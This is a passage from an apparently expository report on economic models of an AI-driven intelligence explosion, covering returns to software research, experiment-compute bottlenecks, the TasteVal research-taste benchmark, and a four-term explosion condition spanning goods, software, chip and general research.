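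Eth and Davidson had considered this problem for training runs. Developers could use better software to shorten training, but would then have less of the efficiency gain left for other purposes. For example, a 30-fold gain in training efficiency might cut the next run to a third of its length and leave a tenfold gain for a larger system. The explosion would then accelerate more slowly, and r would also have to stay above 1. A separate analysis by Davidson found that the need for training would lengthen the time from the first fully automated research to strongly superhuman AI by a factor of between one and three.

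Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Some loops take seconds, such as an AI system rewriting its own instructions and tools, but they improve only a small part of the system and would soon stop yielding gains. Better pretraining, the long first phase of training, takes months. If the generation time stops falling at some minimum while each round still multiplies A by the same factor, growth accelerates for a while and then becomes exponential at a much higher rate. Growth then slows as software approaches its limits.

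This objection matters less for takeoff speed than it might seem to. Ord's theorem concerns infinitely many rounds, but a thousandfold improvement takes only ten doublings, several of which could come in one round. Ord also points out that if AI research went ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress without any change in the shape of the curve. Cunningham and colleagues similarly define self-sustaining acceleration without requiring anything to become infinite.

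The objection is stronger against attempts to detect an explosion from data. Whether the integral is finite depends on f(A) at every future level of A, so measuring r over a few years is not enough to determine it. If capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, growth would clearly be accelerating, but that pattern could continue forever without capability becoming infinite at any finite date.

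### Efficiency and capability

So far in this section, better software has meant more AI workers of the same ability. Ord therefore calls the result a labor explosion, and considers it something of a lower bound because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. Eth and Davidson include gains in intelligence by converting them into an equivalent number of copies. If a more capable system contributes as much to research as twice as many copies of the old one would, they count it as a doubling of software.

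Tadepalli, a researcher at the institute GovAI, doubts that having more researchers can always make up for lower ability. The usual idea production function implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks, as Aghion and colleagues do, and lets software progress raise both capability and efficiency. Capability is the automation share f, the fraction of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is the amount of research that a unit of inference compute yields on those tasks.

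The number of human researchers, N, and the stock of chips are both fixed. A is now the general level of AI technology, and X is the number of AI workers the chips can run, measured in human equivalents:

1 − f = A^(−μ) and X ∝ A^η

The exponents μ and η give the speed at which progress removes human tasks and adds AI workers. The elasticity of substitution between research tasks, e, is below 1. Effective research input R then has two upper limits:

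R ≤ N + X and R ≤ N (1−f)^(−1/(1−e))

The first limit is the total number of researchers, human and AI. The second is what the human researchers could achieve on their remaining tasks with unlimited AI workers. This is the same multiplier that Aghion and colleagues derive. The next table gives R for 100 human researchers and an elasticity of 0.61, the value Tadepalli takes from GATE.

| AI workers | R if AI can do 90% of tasks | R if AI can do 99% of tasks |
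|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| 100,000 | 21,000 | 96,000 |

With 1,000 AI workers, automating more tasks adds almost nothing to R, because the same copies have to cover more work. With 100,000, the tasks still done by humans limit research, and automating most of them raises R more than fourfold.

In the long run, R grows in proportion to the slower of the two limits, A^η or A^(μ/(1−e)). Substituting each into the idea production function shows that progress keeps accelerating only if both of these hold:

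λη/β > 1 and λμ/((1−e)β) > 1

Tadepalli calls the two left sides the efficiency returns and the capability returns. The efficiency returns are the r of the fixed-chip model, since η = 1 when A itself measures efficiency. The capability returns are new, and if they are too low, no amount of efficiency can compensate.

Tadepalli estimates the efficiency returns by dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of research staff. Efficiency growth is a weighted average. Half the weight goes to the cost of running AI models at a fixed score on a set of graduate-level science questions, which better algorithms alone cut by a factor of 3.2 a year. The other half goes to three estimates from training, including the factor of 2.6 over 11 years from Gundlach and colleagues. The average is 0.92 a year in natural logarithms, or a factor of 2.5. Staff at the leading AI companies grew by 0.86, or a factor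 of 2.4, so the efficiency returns are 0.92/0.86 = 1.07.

This result depends heavily on the choice of data. Using only the cost of running models would give efficiency returns of 1.36, while using only the figure from Gundlach and colleagues would give about 0.1. The efficiency returns might therefore be near 1, but it is hard to say more than that.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks and how far AI can do each. Tadepalli uses the time horizon measured by the evaluation group METR. This is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software. Tadepalli then estimates how much research work consists of long tasks. On METR's set of tasks, each doubling of the time horizon would automate about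 60% of the work still left to people. With these estimates, the capability returns are 3.45.

The 60% comes from a curve fitted to only the 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. If the curve also includes tasks of one to four hours, the capability returns fall to about 1.4, which is still enough for acceleration. METR's tasks are also tidier than real research, with a clear scope and automatic scoring, so AI systems may be further from automating the rest of AI research than the calculation suggests.

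Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times. Capability and efficiency both progressed fast enough in 49% of the draws, only capability did in 37%, only efficiency did in 7%, and neither did in 7%. Tadepalli does not treat the 49% as a probability, because the input ranges only cover the published evidence. The finding that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck is more robust, because efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80% of the draws. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs would remove only 24%.

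The model does not include compute for experiments, and it treats AI that surpasses the best people at a task, such as choosing research directions, only as more efficient at that task. It also assumes that people always do some of the tasks. If AI did all of them, the capability condition would disappear, leaving only the efficiency condition, as in Eth and Davidson's model. The efficiency condition held in 56% of the draws, so on these estimates full automation would make an explosion only slightly more likely.

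## Experiment compute as a limit on copied researchers

AI researchers test most of their ideas in experiments, such as training trial models, and copying the researchers does not add chips to run those experiments. The basic fixed-chip model omits this limit because its research input rises in proportion to the number of AI researchers. In practice, a developer might run millions of AI researchers but be able to test few more ideas than its human staff could. Researchers and experiments also compete for hardware, since a chip running an AI researcher cannot run an experiment at the same time.

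### How high research input can rise

To include experiments, we can make research input R a function of AI labor, L, and experiment compute, E. The usual choice is a function with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES). With equal weights on the two inputs, it is

R = (½ L^ρ + ½ E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (e−1)/e

and e is the elasticity of substitution. Let L and E both start at 1, so that R also starts at 1, and then let L grow without limit while E stays fixed. If e is below 1, ρ is negative and L^ρ shrinks toward zero, so R approaches

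(½)^(1/ρ) = 2^(e/(1−e))

At e = 0.7 the exponent is 2.33, and unlimited researchers raise research input at most fivefold. At e = 0.4 they raise it at most 1.6-fold. There is no ceiling when e is 1 or higher, and at e = 1 the function becomes the square root of L × E.

| Elasticity | R with 10 times the AI labor | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
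| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.833 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | no ceiling |

Once R reaches its ceiling, progress slows again as ideas get harder to find. With R fixed at 5, the idea production function implies that the growth rate of software efficiency, A, returns to its starting value when A has risen by a factor of 5^r. If r is 1.2, the central value in Davidson and Houlden's simulation, that happens after a sevenfold improvement. According to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion using an elasticity of 0.7 between labor and capital, taken from a study of US manufacturing. Epoch argued that at that value a software explosion would end after less than a tenfold gain.

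The ceiling also depends on the weights. If a company chooses its inputs to minimize cost, each input's weight equals its share of research spending. Ho and Whitfill put compute's share at about two thirds. With that weight and an elasticity of 0.7, unlimited researchers raise R only 2.6-fold.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when software progress would accelerate on fixed chips. If the elasticity is above 1, the condition is r > 1, as in the model without experiments. If it is exactly 1, the condition is (1−w)r > 1, where w is the weight on experiment compute. If it is below 1, progress can accelerate only if β is negative, meaning ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case a fixed team of human researchers could set off an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

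An elasticity of 1 is therefore less favorable to copied researchers than the absence of a ceiling suggests. With a weight of two thirds on compute, r would have to exceed 3. Ho and Whitfill point out that this is equivalent to dividing every estimate of r by three, which reduces even their 1.9 for language models to about 0.6. They also estimated r using both inputs. Each year since late 2022, OpenAI's compute spending grew by a factor of about 3.7 and its staff by 2.3, while the efficiency of language-model training tripled. This gives an r of about 0.96, or 0.32 after dividing by three.

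### What companies' spending reveals

To estimate the elasticity, Whitfill and Wu looked at how four AI companies responded to prices. Their data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that wants to minimize costs will use more compute per researcher. How much more depends on the elasticity:

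ln(E/L) = constant + e × ln(wage / price of compute)

Here L is human staff, because AI did little research before 2025. If wages rise by 10% relative to the price of compute and a company uses 20% more compute per researcher, the elasticity is about 2.

Over these years the price of an operation fell steeply while wages did not, and compute per employee rose proportionally more than its price fell relative to wages. The estimated elasticity of substitution is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. On this reading, researchers and compute are good substitutes, so limited experiment compute does not put a ceiling on what copied researchers can produce.

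But perhaps an experiment is informative only if it is nearly as large as the training run of a leading model. The relevant input is then the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by its training compute. Leading models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each operation became cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as we would expect if researchers are of little use without experiments. The estimated elasticity in this version is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The elasticity cannot be negative in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At an elasticity of zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments also rises.

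The data include only 27 observations, each of one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. The second estimate then depends only on whether, for a given amount of training compute, companies employed fewer people when relative wages rose. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio of research compute to training compute changed over time.

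The level of the ratio is also in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10%, a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. Different definitions may explain some of this gap. An error in the level would not bias the elasticity if the ratio stayed constant, but there is no public evidence that it did.

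Most robustness checks left the first estimate well above 1 and the second near zero or below. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of all the checks as qualitatively similar, but one alternative calculation of compute prices lowered the first estimate to 0.89. Because that is below 1, it implies a ceiling, though a very high one.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu themselves, call the findings inconclusive, both because of the quality of the data and because nobody knows whether experiments need more compute as training runs grow. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) identifies the same crux. If experiments need proportionally more compute as leading models grow, the limited data suggest that software alone cannot produce an intelligence explosion.

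### Experiments on experiment compute

More years of company accounts would probably not settle the question, because prices, training runs and staff all grew together. Ho and Whitfill propose two kinds of experiment instead. In the first, a funder or company would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much software innovation each group achieved. In the second, researchers would test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they usually do, small experiments are good enough, and Whitfill and Wu's first specification is closer to the truth. The main obstacle is cost. A test at the scale of the leading models takes as much compute as training one, which few organizations can afford.

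Cunningham and colleagues propose randomizing both labor and compute, and suggest using AI labor instead of people to save money. Their cheapest option is to survey managers about how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

A survey of this kind could reveal little about the elasticity. In a CES function with equal weights, doubling the researchers alone raises research input by 38% if the elasticity is 0.7 and by 41% if it is 1. A manager would have to tell these two increases apart to determine whether adding researchers alone can raise research input at most fivefold or without limit. AI labor would make the test cheaper, and also much more informative because an experiment could multiply the number of researchers by 100. Research input would then rise 3.7-fold if the elasticity is 0.7 and tenfold if it is 1.

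### Smaller experiments and slower adjustments

Forethought argues that the elasticity in AI research is probably higher than in manufacturing. Abundant researchers could plan experiments more carefully, run them at smaller scale, stop failing ones early and make all the code more efficient. A washing-machine factory has no real equivalent of a smaller experiment. Whitfill and Wu's second specification can include this effect. If researchers can extrapolate reliably from experiments a thousandth the size of the largest training run, a given budget buys a thousand times as many useful experiments. A constant factor like this raises research input once and leaves the elasticity unchanged. But if AI researchers keep getting better at extrapolating, the limit set by compute keeps rising.

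Forethought's most consequential reply is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. When software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Both inputs then grow in proportion to A. Because the CES function has constant returns to scale, R also grows in proportion to A, whatever the elasticity of substitution, and the condition for acceleration is again r > 1.

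This reply fails if experiments have to keep pace with the leading models, because better software also makes those models more capable and leaves the number of near-frontier experiments unchanged. Forethought responds that training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell over the past decade. Progress in algorithms did not slow, which is hard to reconcile with an elasticity near zero. However, if most past efficiency gains depended on scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, the growth of training runs may have kept progress going.

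Most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital cover short periods, in which firms have to use new workers with their existing equipment and methods. Estimates over longer periods are higher. Forethought cites a 2003 hypothesis by Jones that the long-run elasticity is close to 1 because firms eventually invent production methods suited to the new mix of inputs. AI researchers who think quickly might reorganize their work in days or weeks, so the long-run value would apply almost at once. But they may need experiments to find the better methods, and faster thinking does not shorten training runs.

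The existing estimates also come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied only about twofold, whereas an explosion would change it by factors of thousands. Forethought therefore gives them little weight and relies partly on its judgment that unlimited superhuman researchers speeding up software progress less than tenfold is implausible. This judgment rules out elasticities below 0.77. Forethought's preferred range is 0.833 to 1.

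Forethought concludes that compute is unlikely to prevent the early stages of an explosion but could well stop it later. The table above supports this for the first tenfold increase in AI labor, which multiplies research input by 2.8 at one end of the range and 3.2 at the other. A thousandfold increase multiplies it by 10 and 32 respectively, a much larger difference. Forethought labels the analysis a rough research note and estimates a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute rises 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

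### TasteVal: better researchers instead of more

Suppose that AI researchers choose experiments well enough to learn q times as much from each unit of compute. Effective experiment compute is then qE. When labor is abundant and the elasticity is below 1, R is proportional to qE, so doubling q doubles research input, while doubling the number of researchers adds almost nothing. People who work on AI call this skill research taste. *TastyBench*, an early attempt to measure it in language models, describes it as a multiplier on compute efficiency.

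In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured the part of taste that concerns experiments. They wrote eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model, and kept them unpublished so that no model could have seen the solutions. The AI system under test proposes experiments and interprets the results. A separate coding agent writes the code and runs each experiment on a single H100 chip. This agent is the same in every run, so the tested system's programming skill has little effect on the outcome. Each run ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours in total.

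Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent under the same limits. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard. If the best expert needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier of the 20 models tested, at 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Each run used one AI researcher and one chip, so the gain comes from the quality of researchers rather than their number. If the same multiplier applied to AI research generally, it would raise the fivefold ceiling in the CES example to nearly twelvefold. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

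The multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since. The quality of their final solutions has doubled about every 15 months throughout, so recent models have improved more in how quickly they reach a good result than in how good their final solutions are.

The tasks are easier than research at a leading company in several ways. They have a fast, reliable score, and when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring from two models on four tasks, the multipliers fell by roughly half. The models also never had to choose which problem to work on. None of the 540 solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a genuinely new component, but neither did any of the human solutions.

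*TasteVal* also offers a little direct evidence that AI labor can replace some experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an earlier model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking between experiments instead of sitting idle, it used its experiment compute 1.38 times as efficiently. However, the 95% interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the true effect could be zero.

### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, gives taste its own place in its takeoff model. Coding labor, C, which includes human and AI programmers, combines with experiment compute in a CES function F to determine how many experiments get done. Research taste, T, then multiplies the result:

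R = T × F(C, E)

The elasticity in F is below 1, so AI programmers can speed up experiments only by a limited factor, however many there are, but T has no such limit.

The first milestone in the model is the Automated Coder, an AI system so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original version of the model used METR's time horizons to set the effective compute needed for this milestone. Once AI has automated coding, takeoff speed depends mostly on how quickly taste improves. Suppose that T rises by τ% when A rises by 1%, and that the number of experiments stays at its ceiling. R is then proportional to A^τ, and progress accelerates if τr > 1. The AI Futures Project calls acceleration from improving taste alone a taste-only singularity.

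Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much their results would change the model's forecasts. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI capability. Under the parameters that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project chose in August 2026, taste doubles about every 8 points. Using the faster rate raises the probability of a taste-only singularity from 51% to 88% and moves the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the ability to choose good problems, which they did not measure, improves just as fast.

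In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 10, 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their forecasts earlier. They all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. At this milestone, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given even odds of reaching it before 2029. The group also sees a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

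Their main reason was METR's estimate of how fast progress at Anthropic has become. Lifland and colleagues infer from it that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even with Kokotajlo's August parameters, the model's probability of a speedup that large by November had been less than 4%. They therefore kept only the simulation runs that matched the speedup. In those runs, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher is February 2027. The date is later if the runs must also match a speedup of 1.2 in May, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 is slower than in most of the runs that reach 1.7. Simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

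The February date is less certain than the general shift toward 2027. It comes from a small and unusual fraction of the model's runs, and Lifland and colleagues could not determine why the model had been wrong. The simpler extrapolations, most of which leave out further speedup from automation, still point to 2027 or 2028.

The figure of 1.7 also bears on how easily labor can replace experiment compute. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.4, extra labor alone could speed up research at most 1.6-fold. At an elasticity of 0.7, a 1.7-fold speedup would take 3.4 times as much labor, or about nine times as much if compute has a weight of two thirds. Lifland and colleagues stress that a 1.7-fold acceleration of progress is much more significant than making employees 1.7 times as productive. If their inference from METR's estimate is right, either researchers can replace experiment compute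 more easily than the lowest elasticities imply, or AI is already helping companies choose better experiments.

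## One condition for both channels: Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek

The fixed-chip models leave out investment, and GATE leaves AI workers out of research. A 2026 working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) includes both investment and AI researchers. Tom Davidson, who built the 2023 takeoff simulation, wrote it with the economists Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek. In their model, AI workers can make goods or do research on AI software, chips or technology in general. The main result is an explosion condition with one term for each of these four activities, so we can add the two channels together or remove one.

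### Technologies that speed up one another

If a fixed number of people do research on each technology, growth in each one fades because its β is positive. But progress in one technology can speed up research on another. For example, better chips let software researchers run more experiments, and better software lets chip designers test more designs.

Let S be software efficiency and P the computing power that a dollar buys. With two technologies and constant numbers of researchers,

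dS/dt ∝ S^(1−β_S) P^a

dP/dt ∝ P^(1−β_H) S^b

The exponent a is the percentage by which 1% better chips speed up software research, and b is the percentage by which 1% better software speeds up chip research. The two technologies can grow at steady rates only if β_S g(S) = a g(P) and β_H g(P) = b g(S). Multiplying these equations and canceling the growth rates gives ab = β_S β_H. If ab is larger than β_S β_H, growth is hyperbolic, even though each technology would stall by itself.

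The spillovers do not have to be very strong. With λ = 1, the returns that Davidson and colleagues use imply β_S = 1 and β_H = 0.2, so ab must exceed 0.2. This would hold if 10% better chips made software research 5% faster and 10% better software made chip research 5% faster.

Cunningham and colleagues, who build on this framework, describe the general test for any number of technologies and capital stocks. Each entry in a square table gives the percentage by which 1% more of one technology or capital stock raises the additions to another, or to itself. Growth accelerates if the table's dominant eigenvalue, a standard measure of how strongly its entries reinforce one another, is above 1. For two technologies, this matches the condition on ab.

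### Output that pays for research

Research can also benefit from a richer economy. Suppose general research used only things that money can buy, and a constant share of output paid for them. At a labor share of 0.6, a 1% rise in TFP eventually raises output by 1.67%, since capital accumulates too. Research input rises by the same percentage, which raises TFP by another 0.53% if r is 0.32. The next round adds 0.28%. Because the rounds keep shrinking, they bring the total TFP gain to only 2.1%, so the loop amplifies progress without producing an explosion.

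Even this loop is mostly missing today, because research relies mainly on human labor, which cannot be accumulated. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues describe the present economy as having only one feedback loop, between capital and output, which diminishing returns to capital keep stable.

### The four terms

AI workers turn research labor into something that money can buy. In each activity they do a share f of the tasks, and people do the rest. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1, so 1% more AI workers have the same effect as f% more labor of every kind. (This assumption rules out bottlenecks, though Davidson and colleagues also find that fast enough automation of further tasks can offset them.)

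The number of AI workers is

N = S × P × K_c

where K_c is the value of the chip stock in dollars. To find the explosion condition, we can raise N by 1% and add up the percentages by which N rises again as a result.

| What AI workers do | Eventual effect of 1% more of them | Investment needed |
|---|---|---|
| Make goods | Output and the chip stock rise by f_Y% | Savers must buy more chips |
| Software research | Software efficiency rises by r_S f_S% | None, since existing chips can run the new software |
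| Chip research | Computing power per dollar rises by r_H f_H% | Companies must buy the new chips, but need not spend more than before |
| General research | TFP rises by r_A f_A%, and output and the chip stock by r_A f_A/(1−α)% | Savers must buy more chips |

If these effects add up to more than 1%, each round of feedback is larger than the last, and growth becomes hyperbolic. The explosion condition is therefore

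f_Y + r_S f_S + r_H f_H + r_A f_A/(1−α) > 1

The condition does not include the saving rate, chip prices or the number of researchers. Depreciation drops out for the same reason as in Jones's note on the two-sector case.

If AI workers did no research on software or chips, only the terms f_Y and r_A f_A/(1−α) would remain. The condition would then be equivalent to Aghion and colleagues' condition, rf > 1−α, where α also includes the goods tasks that AI workers have taken over. Davidson and colleagues also let AI workers improve software and chips, the two technologies that determine how many AI workers there are.

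### Thresholds for automation

Davidson and colleagues use a labor share of 0.6 and the economy-wide estimate of r_A = 0.32, so the coefficient on general research is 0.32/0.6, or 0.53. They take r_S to be about 1, within the range of estimates for AI software.

For chips they use r_H = 5, based on the history of Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Bloom and colleagues found that this number grew by about 35% a year while research effort on semiconductors grew by about 7% a year, a ratio of 5. Ideas for better chips have been getting harder to find, but slowly compared with the rate of progress.

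| Where AI workers do tasks | Sum if they do all of them | Share of tasks needed for an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 7.53 | 13% |
| Software and chip research | 6 | 17% |
| Chip research only | 5 | 20% |
| Software research only | 1 | 100% (only just reaches the threshold) |

The 13% threshold is low mainly because of chip research. Without chip research, AI workers would have to do 39% of tasks in the other three activities. Without research on either chips or software, they would have to do 65% of tasks in goods production and general research.

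In the column, Davidson and colleagues write that automating a task in chip research contributes about ten times as much to an explosion as automating one in goods production. With r_H = 5, it contributes five times as much. Their figure of ten roughly matches the ratio of chip research to general research, which is 5/0.53, or about 9.4.

Automation can raise growth substantially without reaching the threshold. Davidson and colleagues calculate that AI workers doing 8% of all tasks would double the long-run growth rate. The effect gets stronger near the threshold because each round of feedback sets off another. When AI workers do 8% of tasks, the four terms sum to 0.6, and a 1% increase in AI workers eventually becomes a 2.5% increase. At 12% of tasks, the sum is 0.9 and the eventual increase is about 10%.

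### Removing terms to separate the channels

We can measure how much an explosion depends on each channel by removing terms from the condition. The next table does this for several patterns of automation. If chip spending is constant, companies still replace old chips with better ones, but goods production and general research stop contributing because they add AI workers only by raising spending. If the stock of chips is frozen, chip research stops contributing too, and only r_S f_S is left.

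| Tasks done by AI workers | All four terms | Constant chip spending | No chip research | Chips frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All goods production, no research | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| All research, no goods production | 6.53 | 6.00 | 1.53 | 1.00 |
| All software research, 5% elsewhere | 1.33 | 1.25 | 1.08 | 1.00 |
| 80% of software research, 5% elsewhere | 1.13 | 1.05 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 15% of everything | 1.13 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
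| 20% of everything | 1.51 | 1.20 | 0.51 | 0.20 |

If AI workers only produce goods, the economy reaches the threshold but does not cross it. It grows exponentially, as in the digital workforce calculation, and any acceleration has to come from progress made by people. The steady growth rate could still be very high. Trammell and Korinek call it a robust result that fully automating production alone would raise growth dramatically.

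Trammell and Korinek are less confident about research, which they say may not transform the economy on its own. In the Davidson et al. model, the sum for research alone is 6.53, far above the threshold. The conclusions differ because the research Trammell and Korinek discuss has the economy-wide returns, which contribute only 0.53 to the sum. Nearly all of the rest comes from chip research.

In the case where AI workers do 80% of software research, the explosion depends on a small amount of automation elsewhere. AI workers do only 5% of chip research, but this adds 0.25 to the sum. Without it the sum is 0.88, and growth does not explode. Software research alone contributes 0.80, so a forecaster who looked only at AI companies' work on algorithms would predict no explosion.

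Automating 15% of everything produces the same sum of 1.13 but relies more on the capital channel. That economy explodes only if spending on chips rises with output, whereas the one with 80% software automation would explode even if that spending stayed constant. Neither would explode if nobody could build better chips.

Chip research, the largest term in the condition, belongs partly to the research channel and partly to the capital channel. A chip design is an idea that any number of factories can use, but it adds no AI workers until a manufacturer makes the chips and someone buys them. Only software research can add AI workers without any investment.

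The four terms cover the number of AI workers but not how capable each one is. Cunningham and colleagues add loops in which higher output pays for larger training runs and more data, which make AI systems more capable. In one of these loops, more capable AI raises output, which pays for more training compute, which makes AI more capable still. This loop needs no new ideas and, if strong enough, could cause acceleration by itself. Cunningham and colleagues leave it out of their calibration because they expect the larger economic loops to be slower. There is also little evidence on how much a given gain in AI capability raises GDP.

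### Dates for the singularity

Davidson and colleagues calibrated a simple simulation to recent trends in AI progress. The table shows how long the simulated economy takes to reach a singularity, the point at which values in the equations become infinite.

| Tasks done by AI workers | Sum of the four terms | Years to the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| All software research, 5% elsewhere | 1.33 | about 6 |
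| 20% of everything | 1.51 | 9 |
| 15% of everything | 1.13 | 16 |
| 80% of software research, 5% elsewhere | 1.13 | about 16 |

A higher sum does not always mean an earlier singularity. Automating 20% of everything gives the highest sum, but the singularity comes three years later than with full software automation. This is probably because software efficiency is already growing much faster than output or TFP. Better software also takes effect at once, while savings take time to become chips and factories.

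In general, the explosion condition tells us whether the growth rate will keep rising, but the date also depends on how high the rate is to begin with. The fixed-chip model makes this easy to calculate. If AI workers do all software research and software efficiency starts out growing at the rate g₀, it becomes infinite after

t* = 1 / ((λ − β) g₀)

Economies that meet the explosion condition by the same margin can reach the singularity at very different times, depending on how fast software efficiency initially grows. Suppose that λ = 1 and r = 1.13, so that λ − β is 0.115. The singularity is just under nine years away if initial growth is 100% a year, 29 years away if it is 30%, and 290 years away if it is 3%.

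The condition also does not measure the margin by which a real economy would pass the threshold. The time to the singularity becomes very long as the sum approaches 1, and Davidson and colleagues say in the column that output may then take many decades to diverge.

The dates also leave out the generation time of each feedback loop, which can be much longer for chips than for software. Ord gives the example that it takes decades to design a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on today's chips. AI researchers might shorten that considerably, and they can also make quicker progress by improving chip designs for existing factories. But the r_H of 5 comes from the growth in transistor numbers, which has depended on new manufacturing techniques. If chip research contributed little in the first ten years, the sum for 80% software automation would at first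 be closer to 0.88 than to 1.13, and a singularity in year 16 would be hard to reach.

Ord recounts a much older model of the chip loop that leaves out this delay. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AIs taking over the research that keeps Moore's Law going. Every doubling of computing speed would double the speed of these AI researchers, so if the first doubling took two years, the second would take one year and the third six months. Computing speed would become infinite after four years. The model assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of work and that the researchers have new chips as soon as they have designed them. Ord objects that Moore's Law has needed ever more labor and capital, and that there are practical limits on how quickly a new generation of chips can go into production.

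### Sensitivity to the returns

The returns to chip research matter most for the thresholds. The next table recalculates the results with lower values.

| r_H | Threshold if automation is equal everywhere | Threshold for chip research alone | Sum with 80% of software research, 5% elsewhere | Sum with all software research, 5% elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13% | 20% | 1.13 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 15% | 25% | 1.08 | 1.28 |
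| 2 | 22% | 50% | 0.98 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 28% | 100% | 0.93 | 1.13 |

r_H may be below 5 for three reasons. First, AI workers depend on computing power per dollar, which has grown more slowly than the number of transistors on a chip. If the price of AI computing halves every 2.5 years, the trend that Erdil and Besiroglu cite, computing power per dollar grows by about 28% a year. Dividing this by the same 7% growth in research effort gives an r_H of 4. Second, part of the past progress came from increasingly expensive factories, but dividing progress by research effort alone attributes all of it to researchers. Third, silicon chips have physical limits, and r_H must fall as chips approach them. The explosion with 80% software automation requires an r_H of at least 2.5, so it could still happen if 5 is an overestimate, as long as 5 is no more than twice the true value.

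The returns to software research, r_S, show the opposite pattern. They hardly affect the threshold for equal automation everywhere. Tadepalli gives a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52 around the estimate of 1.07, and across that interval the threshold falls only from 14% to 11%. But the six-year singularity depends heavily on r_S. With 5% automation elsewhere, full software automation leads to an explosion only if r_S is above 0.67.

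Chess engines are a useful test because their estimated returns are the lowest of the software types studied so far. At their central value of 0.8, the sum for full software automation falls from 1.33 to 1.13, the same as in the 16-year simulations. At 0.5, the low end of the range for chess engines, the sum is 0.83 and growth does not explode. AI software may well have higher returns than chess engines, but a six-year forecast requires r_S to be close to 1 or above it.

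The calibration may also count some progress twice. The estimate of r_A uses TFP growth for the whole economy, which includes gains from better computers and software, and the condition already has separate terms for those gains. Any double counting can't matter much, though, because removing general research completely raises the threshold for equal automation only from 13% to 14%.

All of these returns could fall as the number of researchers grows, because of the limits on parallel research that Trammell describes. The historical data behind r_H cover decades when research effort grew by 7% a year. In a six-year explosion, the number of AI researchers would grow by a factor of thousands or more, and it is unclear whether chip research could be divided among so many. Automating research would probably still lead to a technological explosion, according to Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints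 could delay a technological singularity*.

### Investment and current automation

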